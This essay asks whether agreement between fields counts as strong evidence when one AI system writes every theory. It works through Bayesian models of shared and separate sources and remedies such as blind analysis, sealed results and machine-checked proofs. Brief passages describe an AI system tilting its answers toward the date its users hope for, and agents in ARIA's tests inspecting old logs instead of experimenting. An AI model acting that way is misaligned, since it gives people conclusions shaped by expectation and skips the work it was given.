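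But the agents' choices covered a narrower range. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend to the data by the same standard method. None used relative changes, which 58 per cent of the human teams had used, although the wording of the task may have encouraged trends. Much of the variety came from using two versions of Anthropic's Claude. On market efficiency, every Opus agent chose one kind of measure, and 87 per cent of Sonnet agents chose another. If one version had done all the work, the agents would have disagreed much less about how to measure efficiency.

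Disagreement between runs is partly good news, because it means a system is not bound to produce the same date for every field. Bertran and colleagues also found wide disagreement. On one dataset, even the analyses that passed the audit differed on whether the effect was positive or negative. But they warn that when sound analyses are easy to produce, people can report only the ones they like. Gao and Xiao's whole experiment, in which 150 agents did three rounds of work, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. They estimated that the human study took about 27 years of work.

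Suppose the island's true age is not three million years, and any single analysis has a one in ten chance of giving three million anyway. If the system runs one analysis in each of three fields, all three will give three million by luck about once in a thousand times. If it runs 20 analyses in each field and someone keeps the best match from each, all three will give three million about 68 per cent of the time. Readers who see only the three chosen analyses may find nothing wrong with any of them.

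Shared advice can also reduce variety when nobody hides anything. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities of 100 researchers, each of whom had to make 20 yes-or-no choices about method. How well one choice worked depended on some of the others. For ten of the choices, an AI adviser recommended that everyone copy whichever researcher was currently doing best. This reduced the diversity of methods by 25 per cent on average. The advice reliably improved results only when the adviser's ten choices were fairly separate from the other ten, and it helped most when researchers asked for it in moderation. Otherwise it brought little benefit, and heavy use did harm.

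The adviser works much like the top-rated reports that Gao and Xiao showed to their agents. But the simulated researchers always knew whether a change would improve their results, and they accepted advice only if it would. Real scientists and AI agents often can't tell, so they might adopt advice that makes their work worse. The simulation also has no equivalent of mud and snails, because it covers a community working on one kind of problem.

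### Different questions in different fields

None of these studies measured agreement between theories in different fields. They gave one question, or one dataset, to several models or to many copies of the same model. When one system produces all the theories, it answers different questions about different facts, and its mistakes matter if they support the same conclusion.

The correlation between fields could be lower than the figures in the table. Two models answering the same multiple-choice question have only a few wrong answers to choose from, but a theory of mud and a theory of snail DNA can each be wrong in countless ways, most of which would not give the same date. The correlation could also be higher, because most of the experiments kept the models apart, at least at first. A system that writes theories for several fields may have access to all of them as it writes, and its users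 may have asked for theories that fit together.

Ali comes closest to testing errors across topics, by checking whether a single model tended to get certain questions right or wrong together. He detected no such pattern when the model drew each answer independently. He did find one when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a set of worked examples in the prompt, or shared a random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A shared setting can therefore link a model's errors on different questions, which is a reason to worry about theories that a system writes in a single session.

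The finding that answers are independent is only mildly reassuring about separate sessions, because the test looks for questions whose results vary together from one run to the next. If a model makes the same error in every run, its results don't vary, and the test can't detect the error. A wrong date for the island, learned in training, could be an error of this kind.

The worked example, in which two independent fields give a likelihood ratio of 81, shows roughly how much depends on the missing figure. Suppose instead that one field's agreement is correlated with the other's, equally strongly for true and false dates. At Spiro's figure of 0.77, the ratio would be about 11, hardly better than the 9 that one field gives alone. At 0.4, roughly the correlation between different models in *Preference Optimization*, it would be about 18. Even a correlation of 0.1, far below any in the table,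 would reduce it to about 43.

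## When a shared source strengthens the evidence

A correlation between fields always weakened the evidence in those calculations, as most scientists would expect. The variety-of-evidence thesis states the general principle that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence that is all of one kind. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, recalls that Paul Horwich described it as an "undeniable element of scientific methodology". But the thesis has exceptions. Two agreeing reports from one source can be better evidence than two from separate sources, which seems to favour the case where one AI system has written all the theories.

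### How one source can beat two

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found this exception with a simple model. A source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random, and nobody knows which. On the island, a "yes" would be a report that a field's date is close to three million years, as h claims. Suppose the source has a 0.3 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable source answers yes 20 per cent of the time.

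If h is true, the probability that one source answers yes twice is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.328. If h is false, only an unreliable source can answer yes twice, and the probability is 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.028. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 11.7. With two separate sources, each answers yes with probability 0.44 if h is true and 0.14 if it is false. The ratio is about 3.14 for each source and 9.9 for the two together, so two yes answers are stronger evidence for h here when they come from a single source.

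The single source gives stronger support because its second yes is also evidence that it is reliable. A source that answers at random would probably have contradicted its first answer. If h has a prior probability of 0.5, the first yes raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.3 to 0.52, and the second raises it to 0.84. When two separate sources each answer yes once, the probability that each is reliable rises only to 0.62.

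The general condition is easy to derive. Let r be the probability that a source is reliable (not a correlation here), let a be the rate at which an unreliable source says yes, and write k for the odds of reliability, r/(1 − r). Then

ratio for one source reporting twice = 1 + k/a²

ratio for two sources reporting once each = (1 + k/a)² = 1 + 2k/a + k²/a²

The first is larger when k/a² > 2k/a + k²/a². Multiplying both sides by a²/k gives 1 > 2a + k, or

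2a + r/(1 − r) < 1

In the example the left side is 0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83, so the condition holds. The condition is equivalent to (1 − a)(1 − r) > ½, which means that a single source gives stronger evidence than two separate ones only if, before hearing any reports, we thought it more likely than not that the source was unreliable and would say no. Two yeses from such a source are surprising. If r or a is one half or more, two separate sources always give stronger evidence.

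### If an unreliable source is biased

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, accepts this mathematics but doubts that unreliable sources in science give random results. He imagines an economist who wants to know whether long unemployment benefits raise unemployment in France. She calculates the correlation between the two across industrial countries, then runs the same command again on the same data. The second result will match the first even if the correlation is misleading, perhaps because something else affects both benefits and unemployment. Yet the random model implies that she should treat the match as a sign that her method works.

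His other example is the OPERA experiment, whose physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Most scientists suspected a hidden fault. Claveau thinks that getting the same speed again with the same equipment would not have impressed anyone much, because the same fault would have produced the same result. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector, so ICARUS's measurement was independent of it even though the two groups shared a beam.

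Claveau therefore changes one assumption. An unreliable source is now biased, and always says yes or always says no, whatever the truth. We still give an unreliable source a 20 per cent chance of saying yes the first time, but if it does, it is certain to say yes again. The probability of two yeses is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if h is false and 0.44 if h is true. The ratio is about 3.1, the same as after one report.

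| Number of agreeing reports | One source, random if unreliable | Separate sources | One source, biased if unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 31.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1,340 | 307 | 3.1 |

Separate sources give the same ratio in both models because whether a source is biased or random makes no difference when it reports only once. In the model with biased sources, two separate sources always provide stronger evidence than a single source, provided there is some chance that they are reliable.

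The random column also shows an odd feature of Bovens and Hartmann's model, which is that a long run of agreement never becomes suspicious. Gunn and colleagues' unanimous witnesses, by contrast, became less convincing as their number grew. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* points out the odd feature and uses a third model, in which reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and biased ones lean towards yes without always saying it. A shared source can still give stronger evidence than separate sources in this model, but less often. The condition Landes gives for when it does implies that a yes from a biased source would have to be better evidence for h than a yes from a reliable one, and I find it hard to think of a realistic case.

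### Partly separate sources

Two AI systems trained on much the same literature are only partly separate sources. Claveau extended his model to cover such cases and found that support for a hypothesis sometimes falls as sources become more separate. This happened only when each source was at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable, so he suggested treating the result as a warning about very weak sources. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then let the sources report on different consequences of a hypothesis and found that support could fall in this way no matter how reliable the sources were. They concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

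Landes found a flaw in both papers' measure of partial independence, which produces negative probabilities with some settings. In one case, the probability that the first source is biased towards yes and the second towards no is −0.15 per cent. He proposes a simpler measure, equivalent to assuming that the two sources are fully separate with some probability and otherwise share one state. With this measure and Claveau's biased sources, greater separation between the sources always increases support.

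The mixture also suggests that partial separation adds less support than one might hope. In the running example, two sources with an even chance of being fully separate give a ratio of 4.0, compared with 3.1 for one source and 9.9 for two fully separate sources. Even a 90 per cent chance raises the ratio only to 6.9. If h is false, most of the risk of misleading agreement comes from cases in which the sources share a bias, and these cases matter even when they are rare.

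One of Claveau and Grenier's results doesn't depend on the faulty measure, and it resembles the single-system case more closely than anything else in this literature. Suppose h is now the hypothesis that the sea broke through the island in a single storm. Such a storm would leave a layer of broken shells in the mud one time in three, and a sharp drop in the snails' genetic variety one time in three. Without a storm, each sign would appear one time in a hundred. A system has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable and, if it is unreliable, a 33 per cent chance of answering yes to everything. It reports that it has found the shells, which raises the probability of h from 0.50 to 0.79.

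The system then also reports the drop in genetic variety, and the probability of h falls to 0.67. If the storm happened, both signs would appear only about one time in nine, whereas a system biased towards yes would always report both. The second success therefore makes bias the more likely explanation. If a separate system had reported on the snails, the probability of h would have risen to 0.93.

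A fall of this kind can happen only if a true hypothesis fails to produce the sign more often than a false one produces it. In the earlier worked example, both rates were 10 per cent, so a second field always helped at least a little. The danger is greatest when a theory only loosely predicts what each field should find, but one system finds it in every field.

### The kind of error an AI system makes

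An AI system can make both random and biased errors. A random error, such as a slip in a long calculation or a misread column of figures, may not recur when the system moves to the next field. Agreement between fields is therefore good evidence against random errors, especially in the island example, where an error could produce many different wrong dates. If one error in twenty would give a date near three million years, the ratio is about 172 when one system reports on both fields, compared with 92 for two separate systems. Anyone who worries mainly about random errors has a sound reason to prefer the single system.

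But a wrong date from an old textbook, or a preference for steady rates, would affect the system's work in every field. Claveau's formula applies to these errors. It also applies to a system that guesses the first date at random and then makes the other fields match it, because the probability of several false yeses is then the same as the probability of the first. A single source has the advantage only if its errors arise separately in each field.

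A single source loses this advantage if an unreliable system's answers are even slightly correlated. Suppose the unreliable system repeats its first answer with probability b and otherwise answers independently. The probability that it answers yes twice is then 0.2b + 0.04(1 − b). When b is about 0.05, the ratio for one source falls from 11.7 to 9.9, the same as for two. The correlation between the unreliable system's answers is also b. Researchers have measured correlations several times higher between AI systems' errors, though only on shared questions.

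The result also depends on the rate a. A system with no information about which date its users hope for may rarely produce that date by chance. If it has that information and tends to favor the hoped-for date, it may confirm the date more than half the time, whether or not the date is correct. One source then cannot provide stronger evidence than two, even if the system's errors are otherwise random.

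I think Claveau's model is the better default for a system that writes theories in several fields, especially if it has access to its earlier work. The random model fits the narrower case where separate runs have no access to one another's answers and their errors are known to vary. Even then, repeated runs do little to reveal an error the system makes every time.

### A track record in other fields

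Another argument for relying on one system depends on the source being shared. Suppose the system has dated other islands, and investigators have since confirmed those dates by a method that cannot be used on this one. Those successes are evidence that the system is reliable, so we should trust its date for this island more. They would give us no more reason to trust a date from an unrelated geologist. Bovens and Hartmann include a similar strategy, in which investigators calibrate a doubtful instrument against more reliable ones.

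Correct answers to checked questions can make a shared source's other answers much stronger evidence. Suppose again that the system has a 0.3 probability of being reliable, and that an unreliable system would get each checked question right by luck one time in five. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds of reliability by five. After three correct answers, the probability of reliability is about 0.98, and the likelihood ratio of a single yes on the unchecked question has risen from 3.1 to about 269.

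This assumes that a system reliable on the checked questions is certain to be reliable on the unchecked one. Suppose instead that its reliability carries over with some probability, and that otherwise we are back to 0.3. The table gives the ratio for one yes answer to an unchecked question.

| Checked successes | Certain to carry over | 90% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
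| 1 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 269 | 53.8 | 9.9 |
| Any number | no limit | at most 67.4 | at most 10.3 |

A long record of success can therefore provide only limited evidence, much as agreement does when theories may share an error. Once the system has passed a few checks, further success in the same fields adds very little, and the strength of the evidence for a theory in an unchecked field depends almost entirely on how similar that field is to the checked ones.

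Most importantly, the checked fields must be similar enough that whatever could make the system wrong about the snails could also have made it wrong there. Claveau gives the example of testing a drug's side effects on animals. The results may be accurate for the animals but mislead us about people if a biological mechanism is present in only one of the two. Similarly, correctly dating many lava flows shows that a system can handle argon measurements, but it is little evidence that the system would choose a sound mutation rate.

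The checked and unchecked fields also have to leave the system about the same freedom to choose its answer. Planck's law fixes the spectrum of a furnace exactly, so success there is poor evidence of good judgement where ten values are equally defensible. The system also should not have had a stronger reason to favour one answer in the unchecked field than in the checked ones. If nobody told it what date to expect for the other islands, but it wrote the snail theory after reading the geology, its work on those islands doesn't show whether it would avoid fitting a theory to a date it already knew.

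Some of the checked questions must have had "no" as the right answer, because otherwise a system that makes every set of fields agree would pass them all. The answers must also have been missing from the AI's training data, or it may have only memorized them.

The hardest similarity to secure between checkable and uncheckable fields is in how the system learned. Developers can reward correct answers during training and notice when a method fails if the answers can be checked. In other fields, the system may have learned from what people found convincing. It could then be reliable in the checkable fields because of checking that the other fields lack. Testing it in more checkable fields would not remove this doubt, but it would help if the system did equally well in fields where checking became possible only after its training ended.

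Kelvin's contemporaries had good reason to trust him on problems that experiments could settle, but his estimates of the Earth's age depended on assumptions that no one had tested in the laboratory.

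## What would restore independence

All science shares some assumptions, so no two results are completely independent. Radiometric dating relied on most of the same physics as Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, but it could still expose his error because it did not depend on his false assumptions.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* builds a general test on the same idea. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jostling in water. Brown suspected that the plant's unusual pollen was the cause, so he tried other plants. Then he suspected a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx. The particles still moved. Each experiment was nearly the same as the one before, so a fault in one would probably have spoiled the next. The experiments were far from independent by the usual definitions,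 but each was worth doing because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

On this account, a new line of evidence helps if we would expect it to agree with the earlier evidence under the hypothesis and disagree under a surviving rival. If it agrees, the hypothesis gains the probability that the rival loses. The gain is large if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier evidence well.

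In the worked example, a sceptical reader who starts at 1 per cent reaches about 17 per cent after five fields from one system have agreed. Nearly all of the remaining 83 per cent is the probability that a shared error produced the agreement. The probability that five separate flukes produced it is only about 0.03 per cent. A sixth field from the same system could rule out only the flukes, so it would barely change her confidence. But one field that the shared error cannot affect, with the usual likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the combined ratio from about 20 to about 180 and her confidence to 65 per cent. If that field had a one in a hundred chance of agreeing by luck, instead of one in ten, the combined ratio would be about 1,800 and her confidence about 95 per cent.

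Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) survey critics who hold that agreement between models only ever looks like evidence, because the models are not independent enough. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answer a similar objection from economics. Schupbach's test avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't require two methods to be independent overall. However, somebody has to think of a rival explanation before testing for it, and nobody in 1862 could have designed a test to rule out nuclear fusion.

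Disagreement can be just as useful. Early electron micrographs showed a bag-shaped structure inside bacteria, called the mesosome. Biologists decided it was an artefact when they found that it appeared only in samples prepared in certain ways.

### Measurements made without the system

The most direct remedy is to collect and process the data again without the system. A laboratory that has not seen the system's dates can collect fresh snails, decide in advance which samples to exclude, and correct the readings with its own software. If the dates still agree, the system's handling of the data cannot be the reason. The theory may still not be independent, because new snail data will not show whether the system chose a mutation rate to match the geology.

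Outsiders who cannot repeat the measurements can still find out how much the data processing matters. Gao and Xiao designed a procedure for this and applied it to ten published papers. One AI agent lists the choices that a published study left open. Another rejects the invalid options and sets the statistical test before any results exist. A third runs the analysis with every remaining combination of choices, and a fourth reviews the code. This produced 1,755 estimates. In one paper, 95 per cent of the valid combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3 per cent gave one that was also statistically significant. In another, the figures were 93 and 47 per cent.

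If the snails' date stays near three million years under almost every defensible rule for excluding samples, the system's choice of rule can't explain the date. But an AI agent also draws up the list of rules, and if it misses the same rules the system missed, nobody will test them.

### Predictions for facts nobody has observed

New predictions rule out the possibility that a theory merely reproduces known facts, but they do not automatically rule out a shared error.

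Suppose the island's mud is 60 metres thick, and the system explains this by three million years of settling at 20 metres per million years. If the sea actually arrived two million years ago, the mud settled at 30 metres per million years. The system predicts that a new core from the same bay will also contain about 60 metres of mud. It will be right either way, because the wrong date and the wrong rate cancel out. A better test would be to predict the depth of a layer of volcanic ash that an outside laboratory has dated to one million years ago. The system's theory implies a depth of 20 metres, but the actual depth would be 30.

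Readers also need to know how many predictions failed. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains why we should expect a system that makes discoveries to make mistakes too. It uses a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a training set indicates what share of a well-calibrated model's statements should be absent from that set. Some of those statements will be discoveries and others will be false.

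Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this in two sciences. Their models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's training data ended. Models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. The theory also predicts that a model will produce one falsehood for every discovery if a plausible new statement has a one in two chance of being true, and nine if the chance is one in ten.

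A successful prediction is weak evidence unless the system gave all its predictions to an outsider before the results were known. Success with older results is a poor substitute, because the system may have seen them in training. *InquiTree* (2026) tested agents on research problems taken from published papers and reported that they faltered on papers from after their training data ended.

### Sealed results, and how human measurements drift together

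A laboratory can run the system separately for each field, give each theory and its date to an outsider, and compare the theories only after the outsider has all of them. This rules out copying. Human scientists have needed similar precautions even when nobody was copying on purpose.

Albert Michelson measured the speed of light in 1926 and got 299,796 kilometres a second. Measurements over the next fifteen years clustered around 299,774. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the evidence into a recommended value of 299,776, with an uncertainty of 4. The correct figure is about 299,792, so the consensus was wrong by four times its stated uncertainty. Physicists using new methods found the error only after the Second World War. Several of the earlier experiments had used the same kind of electrical light shutter, so they may have shared an equipment fault as well as an expectation about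 the result.

The charge of the electron has a similar history. Robert Millikan's 1913 value was about 0.6 per cent too low because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Richard Feynman told students in 1974 that later experimenters had reached the right value only gradually. He said that when a result was far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake and found one, but when it was close they looked less hard. Feynman gave no figures, but Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the record for several constants in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that physicists had repeatedly understated their uncertainties.

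Physicists use blind analysis to keep their expectations from influencing their results. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to set it near 340 degrees without telling him the exact value. He measured the angle only after finishing the rest of his work. For the measurement of the muon's magnetism that Fermilab announced in 2021, two people outside the experiment set the main clock to a secret frequency. The team could not calculate its final result until those two people revealed the frequency.

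The same method would work on the island. An outsider could multiply the mineral's argon readings by a secret factor of 1.2 before giving them to the system. At this age the date is nearly proportional to the argon, so a sound analysis that would have given 3 million years now gives 3.6 million. The outsider then divides by 1.2 to recover the original date. But if the system adjusts its choices until the date comes out at 3 million, the corrected date will be 2.5 million and no longer match the other fields.

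Sealing works only if the agents cannot find earlier work. ARIA (2026), the British government's research funding agency, tested agents that had to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment. In early runs where old logs or shared folders were visible, agents sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of experimenting. Sealing also doesn't correct a wrong date that the system learned in training, which could appear in all five envelopes.

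### Models that have read less

A model cannot repeat a date that was never in its training data. Developers could train one model on geology and another on biology, or train a model only on texts written before anyone published a date for the island. Either approach would restore some of the independence that separate theorists provide.

Several groups have limited a model's training text by date. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model of scientific and technical text for every year from 2013 to 2025, each trained from scratch. These models analyse text and do not write theories. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a much larger model that can hold a conversation, trained on English text from before 1931. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general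 relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, and no later text had got into its training data, it could not have copied the answer.

Some later text still gets into the training data. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues blame modern introductions to old books and wrong dates in catalogues. They also found that the newest text-recognition software tends to insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. They used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers during its later training, so modern preferences influenced it even where modern facts did not.

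In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several such models about historical events. By the looser of two standards, talkie gave correct information about 53.3 per cent of events from before its cutoff and 0.9 per cent of later ones. For one version of their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 per cent. The low figures for later events probably understate how much later text leaked into the training data, because a model that recalls only a fifth of the earlier events would also miss most of the leaked ones. If it recalls both kinds equally well, about 3 per cent of the later events left some trace in its training data. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, including one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the catalogue had dated by their first year of publication.

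Other projects have had similar trouble:

- *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, has a known residue of later material amounting to between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of its bytes. That is very roughly 1 to 12 million words.
- *Lüshi-1840* (2026) examines a common test for leaks in a classical Chinese model, which measures how much harder the model finds it to predict accounts of events after its cutoff. The difficulty rose by about as much in a model whose training data included the test text itself, so the test cannot confirm where a model's knowledge stops.
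- The developer of GPT-1900, a model meant to stop at 1900, later made a stricter version. Its description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says that the standard one includes some later data. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version on which the developer built the physics models had also trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Planck published his law of furnace light in 1900, so that model's explanation of furnace light might not be a rediscovery.

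A limit by field would be even harder because biologists cite geological dates. A single sentence saying that the strait opened three million years ago could reveal the date.

Training a model on less text also makes it less capable. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43.3 per cent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 per cent for a smaller modern model and about 25 per cent for guessing. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training on one science can help a model make discoveries in another when combined with training in the target field. A model trained only on biology may therefore be more independent but worse at biology.

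Some substitutes are easier. *IdeaScientist* (2026) limits agents' searches to papers from before 2026, but acknowledges that this does not control what the underlying models have memorized. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, so that a model has to work out the solution. Researchers could similarly give a system the mud and snail data without place or species names. That would make it harder to look up the accepted date, though an unusual pattern in the data might still identify the island.

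### Other developers and other people

A laboratory could also ask a different company's model to write the theory for one field. This rules out errors specific to one developer's training, but models from different developers still share many errors. Levine and colleagues point out that all modern models are closely related because they learned from the web, either directly or from the output of other models.

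In *Wieszcz-XIX*, five modern models applied one written definition of prejudice to the same 301 passages, and the rates they found differed by a factor of 6.3. But models can disagree this much about borderline passages and still have learned the same wrong date for an event.

Adding variety to a single system's answers is a weaker remedy, because the answers still come from one source. Fazelpour and colleagues also simulated an adviser that picked at random from the best current methods, but it reliably helped only under the same conditions as an adviser that gave everyone the same advice. Advice tailored to each researcher's other choices kept more variety and helped in a wider range of cases.

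Human theorists who have never seen the system's work come closest to restoring the independence of separate theorists. They need to work on only one or two of the fields, which makes this more practical. But they may use the same system to search the literature or write their code, and they may already know which date everyone expects.

It is also hard to show afterwards that people worked independently. Einstein and the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs published similar foundations for statistical mechanics in 1902. Einstein later wrote that he had not known of Gibbs's work or Boltzmann's. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) notes that the evidence for his claim is largely his own testimony and the absence of citations, and treats both with caution. A laboratory that wants to claim independence should record what its theorists read and which AI tools they use, starting before they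 begin work.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Software can rule out errors in reasoning almost completely. The program Lean, for example, checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

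If a theorem has a Lean proof, it hardly matters who wrote the proof. Lean does not rely on the texts the model was trained on, so its check is fully independent of the model. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Without a formal proof, authorship matters because the same model could repeat one false step in several manuscripts, making their results seem to support one another.

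For the island, Lean could confirm that a given thickness of mud and a given rate of settling imply a date of three million years, but not that the rate is correct. Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's cooling also combined sound mathematics with a false premise. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) similarly distinguishes formal proof, which is deduction, from creating new explanatory hypotheses.

Deriving a result in several ways has the same limitation. The philosopher Lehtinen argues that agreement between different derivations strengthens the links between assumptions and conclusions but does not by itself make the conclusion highly probable.

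### Comparing the remedies in the five-field example

Some remedies lower c by making a shared error less likely, and others add a result that the error may not affect. The table starts with five agreeing fields from one system and a c of 0.05. Its figures for how many shared errors each remedy would remove are guesses, because nobody has measured this.

| Remedy | What it restores | Assumption | Likelihood ratio |
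|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 |
| Machine-checked proof | Separate checks, for derivations | Removes a tenth of shared errors | 22 |
| Data processed by outsiders | Separate facts | Removes two fifths of shared errors | 33 |
| Sealed results | Part of separate theorists | Removes four fifths of shared errors, so c is 0.01 | 100 |
| Sixth field, another developer's model | Part of separate theorists | Has the same error half the time | 36 |
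| Sixth field, a model that has read less | Part of separate theorists | Has the same error one time in ten, and finds a true date only half the time | 71 |
| Sixth field, human theorists | Separate theorists | Have the same error one time in ten | 100 |
| Sixth field, human theorists | Separate theorists | Never have the same error | 180 |
| One new prediction, lodged in advance | Facts that played no part in the theory | Succeeds one time in ten if the date is wrong | 180 |
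| Best of ten new predictions | Very little | Each succeeds one time in ten if the date is wrong | 31 |

Different guesses would change the order. If most shared errors came from the way the system cleans data, outside processing would be worth more than sealing. But to match one outside field through prevention, a laboratory would have to eliminate eight ninths of all shared errors, which would raise the ratio to 180. It would also have little way of knowing whether it had succeeded. An outside field also tests for errors nobody has thought of, as long as the outsiders don't share them.

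Combining sealing with one fully separate field works better than either alone. Together they give a likelihood ratio of about 900, which raises the sceptical reader's probability from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. Assigning two of the original five fields to separate human teams, with no other precautions, gives a ratio of about 1,580 and raises her probability to 94 per cent.

The outsiders should choose the field in which a wrong theory is least likely to give three million years by chance. On the island this is probably mineral dating, since the theorist's main assumption is how much gas the mineral held at the start. The snails would be a bad choice, because a biologist who has never used the AI system could still get the same wrong date by using a mutation rate based on the geology.
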